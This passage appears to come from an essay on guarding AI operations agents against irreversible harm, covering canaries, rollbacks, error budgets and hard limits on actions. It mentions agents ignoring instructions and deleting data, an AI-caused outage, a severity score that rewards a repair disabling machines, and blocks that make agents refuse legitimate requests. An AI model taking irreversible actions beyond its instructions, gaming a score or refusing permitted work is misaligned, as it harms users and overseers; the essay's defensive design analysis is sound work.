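Faster diagnosis also doesn't show that an agent can safely make changes on its own. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents for running networks and computer systems, ranks tests of canaries and rollbacks above tests on a live system alone. By its standard, making the right change doesn't demonstrate safe autonomy unless the agent can also recognise a bad canary and prepare a rollback.

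Large operators have begun to change their rules after failures that involved AI. Clark and colleagues cite a Business Insider report from March 2026 that Amazon had tightened its code controls after several outages, including one caused by AI. Railway's wider deletion delay and Prisma's tool without a reset command are more specific responses. Both protect data even if an agent ignores its instructions, and also guard against human mistakes.

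### Losses that don't average out

An error budget counts all failures equally, which is reasonable when each one is small and temporary, but one irreversible loss can matter more than thousands of failed requests. Google's chapter compares a fault in a contacts app that stops some profile pictures from loading with one that shows a user someone else's private contacts. If the service's error budget were 250 failed requests a day, a single leak would use only 0.4% of it. Yet Google considers it appropriate to shut the whole service down while engineers investigate such a fault.

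The problem grows with the number of actions. If an agent takes 1,000 irreversible actions and has a 99.9% chance of getting each one right, it meets a 99.9% target on average, but it has about a 63% chance of making at least one irreversible error. STRATUS's severity score has a similar weakness. If all the weights are equal, a repair that clears three alerts and disables two machines counts as an improvement. A leaked password doesn't affect the score unless it sets off an alert.

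A canary can't prevent the first loss either. In the phone number example, suppose the company sends customers their medical results by text. If 2% of the new numbers are wrong, a canary of 100 would send about two people's results to strangers before anyone noticed. The company should therefore hold these messages back during the canary and check the new numbers against the originals before sending them.

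The best answer to this objection is to keep error budgets for failures that someone can repair and set separate, hard limits on irreversible actions. An agent with most of its budget left would still not be allowed to erase a database or send private data to a new recipient. In the phone number example, the agent can only mark duplicates. A separate program erases them after 30 days, and only if the checks have passed and nobody has objected.

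Hard limits can make agents worse at their tasks, as POLAR's blocks did for stronger agents. Kang and colleagues also built a version that asks the customer to confirm instead of refusing, but they have no verified results comparing the two. Asking would let more legitimate requests through, but customers can confirm only what they asked for and may not know what else the action would change.

For the most damaging actions, a company can delay the effect while the agent continues its work, by moving deleted data to storage the agent can't reach or holding a payment until someone has checked it. This doesn't work for actions that lose their value if delayed, such as an urgent warning to customers. For those, someone has to decide in advance whether a wrong action or a late one would do more harm.
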